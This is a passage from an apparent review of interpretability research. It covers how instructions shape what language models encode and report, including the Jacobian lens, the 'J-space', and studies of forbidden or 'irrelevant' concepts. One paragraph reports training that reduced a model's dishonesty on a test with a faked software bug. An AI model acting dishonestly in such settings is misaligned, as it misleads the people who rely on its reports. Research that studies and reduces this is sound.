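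The CKA results for system prompts are also consistent with this, because a prompt can rearrange a query's activations and still leave a particular property readable. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) provides further support from tasks that a prompt specifies by example. A classifier could identify the task from most tokens in the prompt, but activations that could make the model perform the task in a new prompt formed mainly at the token just before the answer. The information available at the answer position also seems to matter most in image models. Abhinandan and colleagues found that placing a question first alters the image's vectors but often leads to worse answers, because the model barely attends to the question when it answers.

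### From yes or no to an open report

Waldis and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to longer answers. A one-word judgment requires the model to report only the property named in the instruction, whereas a radiology report requires it to choose among many findings, and each sentence it writes affects what it writes next.

The properties tested may also be ones that tend to stay stable across instructions. Grammar and plausibility help a model predict the next word of almost any text, so training would encourage it to encode them under every instruction. The same probably holds for a finding that the text states outright, such as a collapsed lung. It is less likely to hold for a conclusion that the model must draw from separate facts, such as that a drug listed at the start of a patient's notes is dangerous given a kidney test near the end. A model might draw that conclusion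 only when the instruction calls for it, and stable probe results for grammar would not be evidence against this.

Even if the model encodes the input the same way under different instructions, some of that information may not reach the answer. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) reports that examples of a task lead a model to remove information irrelevant to that task from its internal vectors. Disabling the attention heads responsible significantly reduced accuracy, especially when the right label did not appear among the examples. If written instructions work the same way, a finding in the input could remain encoded at its own tokens but be missing at the positions where the model generates its answer. However, the study used examples, and instructions act through partly different heads.

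## What makes an encoded fact available for report?

Waldis and colleagues found that probes recover a text's properties about equally well under different instructions, while the model's answers vary much more. So finding a fact in the activations doesn't settle whether the model can put it into words. How the fact is encoded seems to matter. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model's ability to name a fact or reason with it depends largely on a small part of its activations, which they call the J-space. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

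### The Jacobian lens

The researchers find the J-space with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a ranked list of words. Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream at one position in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and, through attention, at later ones. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. The Jacobian gives the rate at which each entry of a final vector changes with each entry of the middle-layer vector.

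A Jacobian from a single text partly reflects the peculiarities of that text. An activation for "basketball" might promote "tall" in one sentence and "Chicago" in another. Averaging over many texts mostly cancels such effects and leaves the words that the activation promotes in general:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same or a later position. Because the average includes later positions, the lens detects words the model might output at some point, not only the next one. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, but ten were enough to outperform two older methods.

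To read an activation h, they apply the average matrix and then treat the result as if it came from the last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the fixed matrix that turns a final vector into a score for every token, and "norm" is the rescaling the model performs just before that step. Sorting the tokens by score gives the list of words.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so treats the middle layers as if they used the same coordinates as the last one. An online explainer, *J-Space* (2026), compares it with the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spider" is recognisable only after layer 26 with the logit lens. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

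### From a list of words to the J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than residual-stream dimensions, so mixtures of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. The directions pick out something distinctive only if each mixture is limited to a few of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding positive amounts of a few directions, usually no more than 25. The nearest such vector to an activation is its J-space component, and the rest of the activation is the remainder.

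To estimate how many directions are active at once, the researchers added them one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The estimate for the middle layers was typically about 25. Those directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations, beyond what the same number of random directions explained. Variance measures how much activations differ from case to case, and a small difference can have a large effect on the output. *J-Space* points out that the 10% figure is not the share of the model's dimensions or information in the J-space.

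The J-space has meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers, the word lists are mostly noise, either because nothing there is reportable yet or because the lens can't read it. In the last few layers, the lists mostly contain predictions of the next token.

The researchers also use the lens directions to replace one concept with another. They measure how much of each direction an activation contains and exchange the two amounts:

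c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the two directions side by side, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse (which finds the amount of each direction even when the two aren't at right angles), and σ exchanges the two entries of c. In an invented example, an activation has three entries, with the "spider" direction along the first and the "ant" direction along the second. The swap turns (5, 1, 7) into (1, 5, 7) and leaves the third entry, which stands for everything else, unchanged.

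When the researchers made this swap in Sonnet 4.5 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The model had evidently used "spider" as a step towards the answer, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

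### A small component with most of the control

Gurnee and colleagues derived lens directions from effects on a model's output, so it's hardly surprising that these directions influence what the model says. For a stronger test, they started with a representation obtained another way. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting concept vector into a J-space component, built from up to 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

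Next they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with an item that wasn't among its ten most likely answers, and checked whether the new item reached the top five.

| What they swapped | New item reached the top five |
|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
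| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, so a smaller change doesn't explain the remainder's poor result. Even its 5% success rate seems to have depended on the J-space, because the remainder had no effect when they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values. A place in the top five is a lenient standard, since the model may still name its original choice, but they applied the same standard to both components.

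A concept can also be available without the model mentioning it. In another test, the researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the lens direction for "lightning" throughout the user's turn. The model mentioned lightning only when it got to the part of its reply where it said what it had detected. The same method worked for most of the concepts they tried.

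Information in the J-space still has to reach the position where the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that copied lens directions most strongly and faithfully. Switching these heads off cut the rate at which the model reported an implanted concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads didn't lower it. Switching off the selected heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. A fact could therefore be in the J-space at its own position but go unreported because these heads didn't carry it forward.

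### The same text under different questions

If reports depend on the J-space, asking for a report should change what the J-space contains. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by asking the model, before the same passage, either to predict the next word or to name a property that its prediction would need to respect. The passage's tokens were identical in both cases, so any difference in the word lists at those tokens had to come from the question.

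The earlier adjective example came from this experiment. The label appeared only when the question asked for the part of speech, and the tense label "past" appeared only when the question asked when the events took place. The researchers published similar examples for dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. The model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" whether or not a label for the dialect was in the J-space. Labels appeared at several positions when the model had to name the property, but at few or none when it was asked for the next word.

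Some of this difference may come from the wording of the question. A question about parts of speech could make "adjective" more likely to appear regardless of the passage. Counting how often wrong labels, such as "noun", also appear would show how much of the effect depends on the passage.

The line-width experiment is harder to explain this way. To continue a text with line breaks at a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The researchers gave the model such texts with three different tasks. They also changed every count in the forties to the matching count in the sixties, at every position. The table gives the results for one passage.

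| Task | Answer | Numbers in the word lists | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Line breaks at about the right column | None | Same line breaks |
| State the line width | 46 | At 20 positions | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the width | F | At more than 20 positions | S |

The pattern was similar across 11 passages. The model used the count in all three tasks, but the count entered the J-space only when the model had to state it or reason with it. Numbers were most common in the first-letter task, even though the model never wrote one there, so the lists don't just anticipate the answer. The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because a swap can have little effect when the J-space contains no numbers to exchange.

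### Turning Spanish into French

A third experiment tested what happens when the label is present under every task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages whose language was obvious but never named, and exchanged the lens coordinates for that language and another one across the question's tokens. These were the results for a Spanish passage:

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
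|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (a French sentence interrupts it) | Yes | Yes |

The swap also changed the word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and the country's currency before the euro from "Peseta" to "Franc". Across eight passages, answers in the first two kinds of task changed with the swap almost every time, while answers in the last two hardly changed. Yet "Spanish" appeared in the word lists about equally often in all four. The rule that a label enters the J-space only when a task needs it therefore holds for line widths but not for languages, where a label can be present without the task depending on it.

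The swap covered the question's tokens, so the model could presumably still detect Spanish from the passage itself when it continued the text. But the same information was available when the researchers asked it to name the language, and it gave the swapped answer.

Detecting the French sentence is also a report in the ordinary sense, since the model had to answer a question about the text, and it could do so without the J-space label for the language. The label seems to matter when the model must name the fact or combine it with other knowledge, but not for every question about it. Similarly, a model might be able to answer "Is anything wrong in this scan?" from information it couldn't yet put into the words "collapsed lung".

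### Tasks that survive without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested which abilities depend on the J-space by removing the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well on multiple-choice questions, sentiment, grammaticality judgments, and questions whose answer it could copy from a passage. It fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on analogies, translation, summarisation, and questions with an unstated intermediate step. Mathematics suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced some of what it would otherwise have held in the J-space.

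If a radiology text explicitly states that the lung has collapsed, the model might be able to copy the finding, much as it copies an answer from a passage. Writing a work-up is closer to summarisation, which did need the J-space. The experiment can't show which comparison is better. The researchers deliberately left alone any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so they tested internal reasoning rather than the final step of putting something into words.

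### Does the instruction change the rest of the representation?

The question before a passage changed what was in the J-space at the passage's tokens. This seems to conflict with Waldis and colleagues' finding that probe results at the input tokens varied by at most 0.7 points between prompts. An appendix experiment in the Anthropic study suggests how both results can be right.

Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a text had a property it didn't have, for example: "Imagine that the following code is written in Python", followed by JavaScript. They did the same with tense, part of speech and capital letters, using 24 texts for each. For comparison, they included texts that really had the property, such as actual Python code. At the text's tokens they took two measurements:

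- the strength of the lens directions for words naming the property, such as "python"
- the output of a probe for the property itself, after removing up to 25 lens directions from the probe

The instruction typically raised the first measurement by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one, whereas real examples moved the probe by three to six. Conversely, a past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the word list.

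An instruction can add a label to the J-space while leaving the underlying encoding of the text largely unchanged. A probe for grammar or plausibility can rely on that encoding and would gain little from a label that occupies a few directions at a few positions. Waldis and colleagues could therefore find almost no change at the input even if the instruction altered the J-space there. The marks that Sen Sharma and colleagues found on list items are a comparable case.

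The same account fits the small average drop, 4.0 points, when the instruction is hidden while the model processes the input. If the model sees the instruction only later, it can still form the label at the instruction's own tokens or just before answering. The account fits the grammar result less well. Hiding the instruction caused a 13-point drop there, which would make sense if the model normally wrote its judgment into the J-space while reading, but Sonnet 4.5 could still judge acceptability with much of its J-space removed.

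This reconciliation combines results from different models, since Waldis and colleagues tested open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in their main experiments. The appendix also tests an unusual instruction. A model that really re-encoded JavaScript as Python would get worse at predicting the code, so training discourages this. An instruction to concentrate on a nodule doesn't require the model to represent anything false, and it might weaken the encoding of the collapsed lung in a way that an "imagine" instruction wouldn't reveal. Finally, a shift of one standard deviation would be a third of the full effect for a property where a real example moves the probe by only three.

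### The comparison with human awareness

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate assessments of the study by outside experts whom Anthropic invited to respond. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the study. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without awareness, and a small selection of information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available to other processes, including speech.

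Dehaene and Naccache see the line-width result as an example of "the same information passing from an automatic to an accessible regime on demand". They regard the whole study as a landmark but list differences from the brain. The J-space is a set of directions in units that also carry other information, whereas the theory predicts dedicated neurons. A transformer also has no feedback loops within a single pass through its layers. A model may be able to report a result but not the method behind it. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier Anthropic work in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

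They also asked for evidence of what they call ignition, the theory's prediction that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues responded with a new experiment in which they blended the vectors for two country names and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they were usually close to the activations for one country or the other. This measurement didn't use the lens, so it also supports the claim that something changes at that depth.

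According to the workspace theory, people counting basketball passes can miss the gorilla because the workspace has limited capacity. Limited capacity might also explain the missing lung, if a detailed work-up of the nodule filled the J-space. The J-space holds fewer separate ideas than the figure of 25 active directions suggests, because many of those directions represent aspects of the same idea. After the single word "shark", for instance, Sonnet 4.5's word list included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at once across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. A single colour word after a list of animals displaced most of the animals.

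Crowding is real, but it probably explains omissions less well in models than in people. Each token position has its own J-space, and attention can retrieve what earlier positions held. A finding that doesn't fit in the J-space at one token can appear there at the next, so lack of room alone wouldn't keep a collapsed lung out of a report several hundred words long.

### Words that the lens cannot name

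The lens has one direction per token, so it can't directly show a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and a term like "pneumothorax" may well appear as a fragment that a researcher would overlook. In the same set of commentaries, Butlin and colleagues add that a model's real workspace may not be organised by words at all. It might have one direction for a dog that acts and another for a dog that is acted on. The lens would miss some or all of the activity in such directions.

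This matters most when a result depends on a label being absent. If "adjective" is missing from the word lists, the model may still hold the idea in the workspace in a form the lens doesn't detect.

Gurnee and colleagues built an extended version of the lens to address the problem. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write short passages that led up to the word without using it, then averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, the original lens did much worse as the step's name took up more tokens, while the extended lens did about equally well at every length. The extended lens also has faults, such as sometimes showing the final answer too early. The paired-question and line-width results came from the original lens, so repeating those experiments with the extended one would be a useful check.

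### Is the result built into the method?

A more fundamental worry is circularity. Gurnee and colleagues chose the lens directions for their effect on output, then found that these directions have unusual influence on output. Butlin and colleagues raise a version of this objection, suggesting that the directions might have strong effects for unrelated reasons and have little in common except the method that found them.

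The objection weakens the comparison between 59% and 5%, because the remainder is by definition what is left after removing directions that promote words. It applies less to the other results. If a swap simply pushed the model towards saying "French", it wouldn't make the model answer "Victor Hugo" or "Franc". Swapping the unstated step in a two-step question also took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the direction for "spider" didn't work merely by containing some of the direction for "8".

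The extent of this flexibility is less clear. In a larger test, the researchers tried the same swap with different questions, such as replacing France with China before asking for the capital, the language or the continent. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words never succeeded. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens directions for number words may not match the ones the model uses.

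Butlin and colleagues conclude that the study provides strong evidence for a privileged set of representations, but not yet for a single unified workspace. The first, weaker claim is enough to explain why a model can report one encoded fact and not another.

### Small samples and open models

The experiments that vary only the task are small. The paired questions have six published examples, the line-width test used 11 passages, and the language test used eight. Even if a swap worked on all eight passages, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would extend down to 63%. The contrast between tasks is too sharp to be plausibly due to chance, but eight passages are too few to show how often it would occur in other texts.

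Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary and, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping a concept changed the model's reports in the expected direction, though weakly. The lens also recovered unstated steps in multilingual tasks, and swapping those steps changed the answers. The boundaries between groups of layers were less distinct than in Claude. Tests of planning in poetry and of arithmetic failed, and Nanda tentatively attributes this to experimental error or to the weaker model.

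On factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping that step, so the model may not have reasoned in two stages. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that are closely related inside the model.

Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful, imperfect access to it. However, the Qwen replication doesn't include the paired-question, line-width or language-swap experiments, so it doesn't corroborate the results most directly relevant to instructions. The Gemma example in *J-Space* shows that the lens can produce sensible words in a small model, but it doesn't test whether those words affect the answer.

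### What puts a fact there?

Gurnee and colleagues showed that the same information can be inside or outside the J-space depending on the task, but they haven't identified the mechanism that moves it. One clue comes from research they cite by Bogdan and Lindsey, which found that a model can store a person's name or traits in one format while the text is about that person and in another once the text has moved on. The model could use only the first format to answer explicit questions. Information about a collapsed lung, if mentioned before a long description of a nodule, might similarly end up in a format that is harder to report, though the research wasn't designed to test instructions.

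Training can also change what enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it on answers that drew on ethical principles. When they then tested it without interruptions, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in the J-space more often. The model's average dishonesty score also fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test in which an earlier turn had faked a software bug. Removing the directions for 176 related words raised the score to 0.22, so the new J-space content accounted for most of the improvement. On a second honesty test, removing such directions reversed only part of the gain.

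The training covered only what the model would say if asked, but it also changed what information was available to the model when no one asked. If the same is true of medical findings, training a model to answer "Did you notice anything else?" after a narrow task could make a collapsed lung more available to it during the task, though the model might still leave the finding out of its answer to the task.

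## What happens inside a model told to ignore or not mention something?

The instruction "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" excludes the collapsed lung without naming it. Other instructions, such as an order not to mention a competitor, name what they exclude. This puts the excluded concept into the prompt, and the model has to process it to comply.

Models respond differently to three instructions that are easy to confuse. "Don't mention white bears" restricts only the output, so a model that represents white bears throughout but never writes about them complies fully. "Don't think about white bears" restricts the activations, so the same model would violate it. "White bears are irrelevant to this task" describes what the task needs without forbidding anything.

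In a 1987 psychology study, Wegner and colleagues showed that telling people not to think about a white bear can make the thought more prominent.

### Forbidding a word

To find out whether a model still represents something it has orders not to mention, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on 136 short writing prompts covering 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm. Each prompt came in five versions:

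| Version | Added to "Describe an arctic environment." |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing |
| Mention | "Include white bear in the description." |
| Direct suppression | "Do not mention white bear." |
| Indirect suppression | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." |
| Unrelated suppression | "Do not mention flowers." |

For each concept, the researchers trained probes on sentences that contained it and on similar sentences that didn't, such as one about a seal on a frozen shore. Each probe gives a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the activations indicate the concept. The researchers read the activations in three ways. The table shows the layer where direct suppression differed most from the absent version.

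| Tokens used | Layer | Absent | Suppressed | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's own tokens | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Average of all tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Last token only | 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The forbidden concept stayed readable through nearly the whole network when its score was averaged over all tokens. At the last token, its score peaked around layers 1 to 4 and then faded, while a requested concept remained readable through the middle and later layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model activates the concept while parsing the instruction and that later layers then weaken it.

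The early peak at the last token may have a simpler cause. The suppression prompt ends with "white bear", whereas the mention prompt ends with "in the description". Early layers often pick up information from neighbouring words, so the end of the suppression prompt would contain information about the bear whatever the instruction was. This would also explain why the mentioned concept scored no higher there than an absent one.

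Word order can't easily explain the difference in the later layers, because the requested concept was easier to read there even though it was further from the last token, where the model starts its answer. The pattern would fit a model that keeps a forbidden concept at the concept's own tokens but mostly doesn't carry it forward to the last token.

### The word is already in the prompt

A probe should be able to find "white bear" in a prompt that contains those words, so high scores under suppression are unsurprising. At the concept's own tokens, the layer 0 scores were 0.80 under both suppression and mention, compared with 0.22 when the concept was absent. Layer 0 appears to be the model's input, before any attention or MLP block has acted, since the analysis lists 33 layers for a 32-layer model. Most of the difference between having the concept in the prompt and leaving it out therefore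 existed before the model had processed the instruction. In the later layers reported, the scores for suppression and mention differed by at most 0.074.

The indirect version of the prompt avoids the name. Averaged over layers, Llama's probe score was 0.14 with the concept absent, 0.55 when the prompt forbade a description of it, and 0.77 when the prompt asked for it by name. The order was the same in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The exact name therefore can't be the whole explanation, but "large white mammal" and "arctic regions" are still strong clues to a polar bear. In Mistral, the indirect effect was largest at layer 0, where the activations hold only the individual words, so related vocabulary must account for the effect at least at that layer.

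A better control would keep the description and change only what the instruction asks, for instance by telling the model to include a large white arctic mammal. If forbidding a concept made it more active, the score would be higher under the prohibition than under the request. When the prompt named the concept instead of describing it, the request usually scored higher. So Ramnauth and Scassellati don't claim to have found the strong human effect, in which suppressing a thought makes it more accessible than usual. They found that a forbidden concept is less readable than a requested one but much more readable than one the prompt never raises.

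### Attention to the forbidden word

Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured the model's attention to the concept's tokens. Their text gives averages of 0.001 under suppression and 0.012 under mention, with a difference of −0.002, but these numbers are inconsistent. Their table gives 0.01189 for mention and a difference of −0.00194, which puts suppression at about 0.010. The 0.001 is probably an error, and suppression lowered average attention by about 16%, not by the more than 90% that 0.001 would imply.

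Some heads attended more to the concept under suppression than under mention. Head 4 in layer 14 gave the concept's tokens 0.068 more of its attention, with a 95% interval of 0.061 to 0.076. The increase is much larger than the noise, but word order could explain it, because it again differs between the two prompts. A head that attends more to recent words would give "white bear" more attention when it comes at the end.

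Comparing against control prompts that forbid something unrelated should remove effects common to all prohibitions. On average, forbidding the concept drew only 0.0009 more attention to its tokens than forbidding something else (p = .55). The comparison has only seven pairs of prompts, presumably because a prompt about flowers rarely contains the words "white bear" for the model to attend to. That is too few to show whether the average changes. The 95% interval runs from −0.0016 to 0.0036, so the true effect could be over a third of the control's average of 0.0095.

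Head 4 in layer 14 also ranked first in this comparison, with a difference of 0.053 (p = .0057). Among 1,024 heads, about six would reach that level by chance. Ranking first in both comparisons makes a chance result less likely, although both use the same suppression prompts. Even a real increase wouldn't show what the head does, since attention to a forbidden word could help keep it out of the answer, and nobody tested the head's role by removing it.

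### Does the concept leak into the answer?

Llama named the concept in 48.3% of its answers when the prompt asked for it, 10.0% when nothing raised it, and 12.3% when the prompt forbade something else. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded suppression answers that named the concept, so the reported rate is zero under both direct and indirect suppression. Their analysis includes 375 of 408 direct-suppression answers. If the other 33 were excluded for naming the concept, Llama named it in about 8% of direct-suppression answers, only slightly less often than when nothing raised it. Llama also left the concept out of about half the answers that were supposed to include it, so it seems to have followed these instructions only loosely.

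The remaining answers were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to the absent version. Similarity was 0.012 higher, a tenth of the effect of asking for the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as leakage, citing, for example, answers that avoid the term "self-harm" but discuss crisis management and safety planning.

The comparison with the unrelated control gives the opposite result. Forbidding flowers left the answers 0.0115 closer to the white bear than forbidding the bear itself did. This comparison is also unfair, because answers that named the concept stayed in the control group and raised its similarity. The evidence for leakage is currently weak, and dropping such answers from every condition would settle whether there is any.

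### "Think about aquariums"

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model can follow an instruction about its own activations. Lindsey told Claude models to write a given sentence and, while doing so, either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The model writes the same sentence in both cases, so a difference in the activations can't come from the output.

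Lindsey measured how strongly a model represents aquariums by taking the cosine similarity between a concept vector for aquariums and the model's activations at each token of the copied sentence. The vector was built from the prompt "Tell me about aquariums" in the same way as in the J-space experiments. Vectors for unrelated words provide a baseline, since any concept vector may be somewhat similar to the activations by chance.

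Every Claude model represented the word above baseline when told to think about it, and more strongly than when told not to. This gap typically appeared in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end. Most models also represented the word slightly above baseline when told not to think about it. In Opus 4.1, the signal came in bursts at particular tokens, with no obvious pattern.

"If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" and the equivalent threat of punishment produced nearly the same gap as the direct instructions. Other pairs of positive and negative sentences, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller gap or none. The same was true when the reward depended on the user, rather than the model, thinking about the word. The effect therefore depends on more than whether the word appears near positive or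 negative language.

A replication in July 2026 extended the experiment to 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with between 0.3 billion and 235 billion parameters. It used 50 words and 50 sentences, and compared every layer with the range of similarities for unrelated concepts. In all 14 models, similarity to the word was above that range when the model was told to think about it, and stayed near the range, often slightly on the positive side, when the model was told not to.

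Lindsey found a larger gap in earlier and less capable Claude models. To compare models of different sizes, the replication took each word's gap at the layer where it was largest and divided it by the gap's standard deviation across sentences. The results showed no clear trend with size in Qwen3 or Gemma 3, but each family has too few models to rule one out. Even models with under a billion parameters show the gap, so it probably doesn't require a model to have sophisticated awareness of its own states.

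### Silent representations

In Opus 4.1, the representation of "aquariums" rises in the middle of the network and falls back to baseline by the final layer. Lindsey calls such a representation silent because it is gone before it can influence the model's choice of next token. In the older Claude 3 models, the representation is still above baseline at the final layer, which Lindsey describes as a "motor impulse" to say the word.

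In the replication, silent representations were clearest in the two largest Qwen3 models tested and did not appear in Tulu 3. The pattern can also vary by word. In Qwen3-14B, the representation of "mirrors" faded by the last layer, but that of "denim" did not. "Motor impulse" may be too strong a term, because the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were very likely to copy the whole sentence correctly, even where the extra word's representation was strongest in the last layer.

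Lindsey suggests that more capable models may simply be more confident about the next token, so that the token's representation masks everything else in the last layers. The replication checked whether words faded at the layers where this confidence formed. Models usually became confident before the word faded, but when confidence formed at a later layer, the word didn't reliably fade later too. The relationship was significant in only two models on one measure of confidence, and in no models on another.

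Silent representations matter for omissions because they show that a concept can be active in a network's middle layers and leave no trace in the text. The concept is gone by the last layer, so a probe there would miss it. But the model would not be expected to write "aquariums" in a sentence about something else, so the concept may have faded without any specific mechanism for suppressing the word.

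### A possible mechanism

Attention heads probably carry a little of every earlier word to later positions, which would account for the weak signal under "don't think". To explain why "think" strengthens it, Lindsey proposes that the model rates how much attention a token or sentence deserves and stores the rating in the keys. If a tag adds a vector τ to a key k, the attention score becomes:

q · (k + τ) / √d = q · k / √d + q · τ / √d

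Here q is the query and d is the length of the key. A tag that raises a token's score by 2 multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A tag pointing the other way would divide the weight by the same factor. Lindsey suspects that the mechanism developed for requests to talk about a topic and that "think about" instructions also use it.

Nobody has tested this directly, but causal masking limits where the tag could be. In the prompts about incentives, "rewarded" or "punished" comes after "aquariums", so the activations at "aquariums", including its keys, are identical under both prompts. Yet the model represents the word more strongly under the reward prompt. A tag on the word itself can't produce that difference. The tag would have to be on later tokens, such as those of the copied sentence, or the difference would have to come from the queries.

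Activation patching could narrow this down further. A researcher could take the keys of the prompt tokens after "aquariums" from the reward run, insert them into the punishment run and check whether the representation gets stronger. Patching the values separately would show whether the instruction changes which tokens the heads attend to or what information they copy from those tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that models can label parts of their input for later use, in this case items in a list, but those labels recorded whether an item matched a question, not how much attention the model should give it.

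### Calling something irrelevant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar experiment on only the J-space, the part of the activations tied to words the model is disposed to say. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Midway through "crookedly", the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into lists of words, ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. When the model had to calculate 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers.

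Gurnee and colleagues compared several kinds of instruction, most of them in five to eight different wordings. They counted a trial as positive if the target word came first in the list at any layer and any copied token. For the tests with categories and arithmetic, the order was:

| Prompt | How often the target appeared |
|---|---|
| No instruction | Almost never |
| "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below a bare mention |
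| X mentioned, with no instruction about it | On most trials |
| "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as a bare mention |
| "Concentrate on X while you write" | Slightly more often than a bare mention |

Gurnee and colleagues compare the result for "irrelevant" with the white-bear effect, because the target appeared more often than with no instruction. But the prompts with no instruction didn't contain the target, so the increase may come entirely from naming it. Compared with a bare mention, which is a fairer baseline, "don't think" had almost no effect, while "irrelevant" kept the target out of the J-space on many trials.

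This seems to conflict with the clear gap Lindsey found between "think" and "don't think", but the measures differ. The J-space test counts a concept that ranks first at a single token the same as one that ranks first throughout the sentence, whereas Lindsey averaged the concept's strength over all the tokens. A concept could easily become weaker on average and still rank first somewhere. In the replication on open models, the "concentrate" and "irrelevant" wordings gave no more control over the concept vectors than "think" and "don't think" did. Since the J-space holds only a small part of a concept vector, "irrelevant" could remove a word from the J-space with little effect on the whole vector.

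It is unclear why calling something irrelevant works better than prohibiting it. The reason may be that a prohibition gives the model something to check its output against, while a statement of irrelevance gives it nothing further to do. In "X is irrelevant to this task", X comes before the words that dismiss it, so the dismissal can't change how the model encodes X at that position and can only take effect afterwards.

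A model's failure to suppress a thought may itself show up in its internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about each of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Words beginning with "fail" appeared near the top of the lists on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. The forbidden concept also appeared on nearly every trial, so there were too few successful suppressions to show whether the failure or just the prohibition produced these words.

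### Needing a concept in order to avoid it

In an appendix to the same study, Gurnee and colleagues test whether an active forbidden concept has any effect, which none of these experiments shows. They use a concept that the prompt implies but never names. For example, one sentence mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model has to name either the country described or a different one. They removed the lens direction for "France" from either an early or a late part of the range of layers where the J-space has meaningful content. They used 63 items on which the model normally did both tasks well.

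| Direction removed from | Naming France when asked to | Naming France when asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers (38 to 54% of the way through) | Almost unchanged | About five times as likely |
| Late layers (75 to 92%) | Less likely | Less likely |

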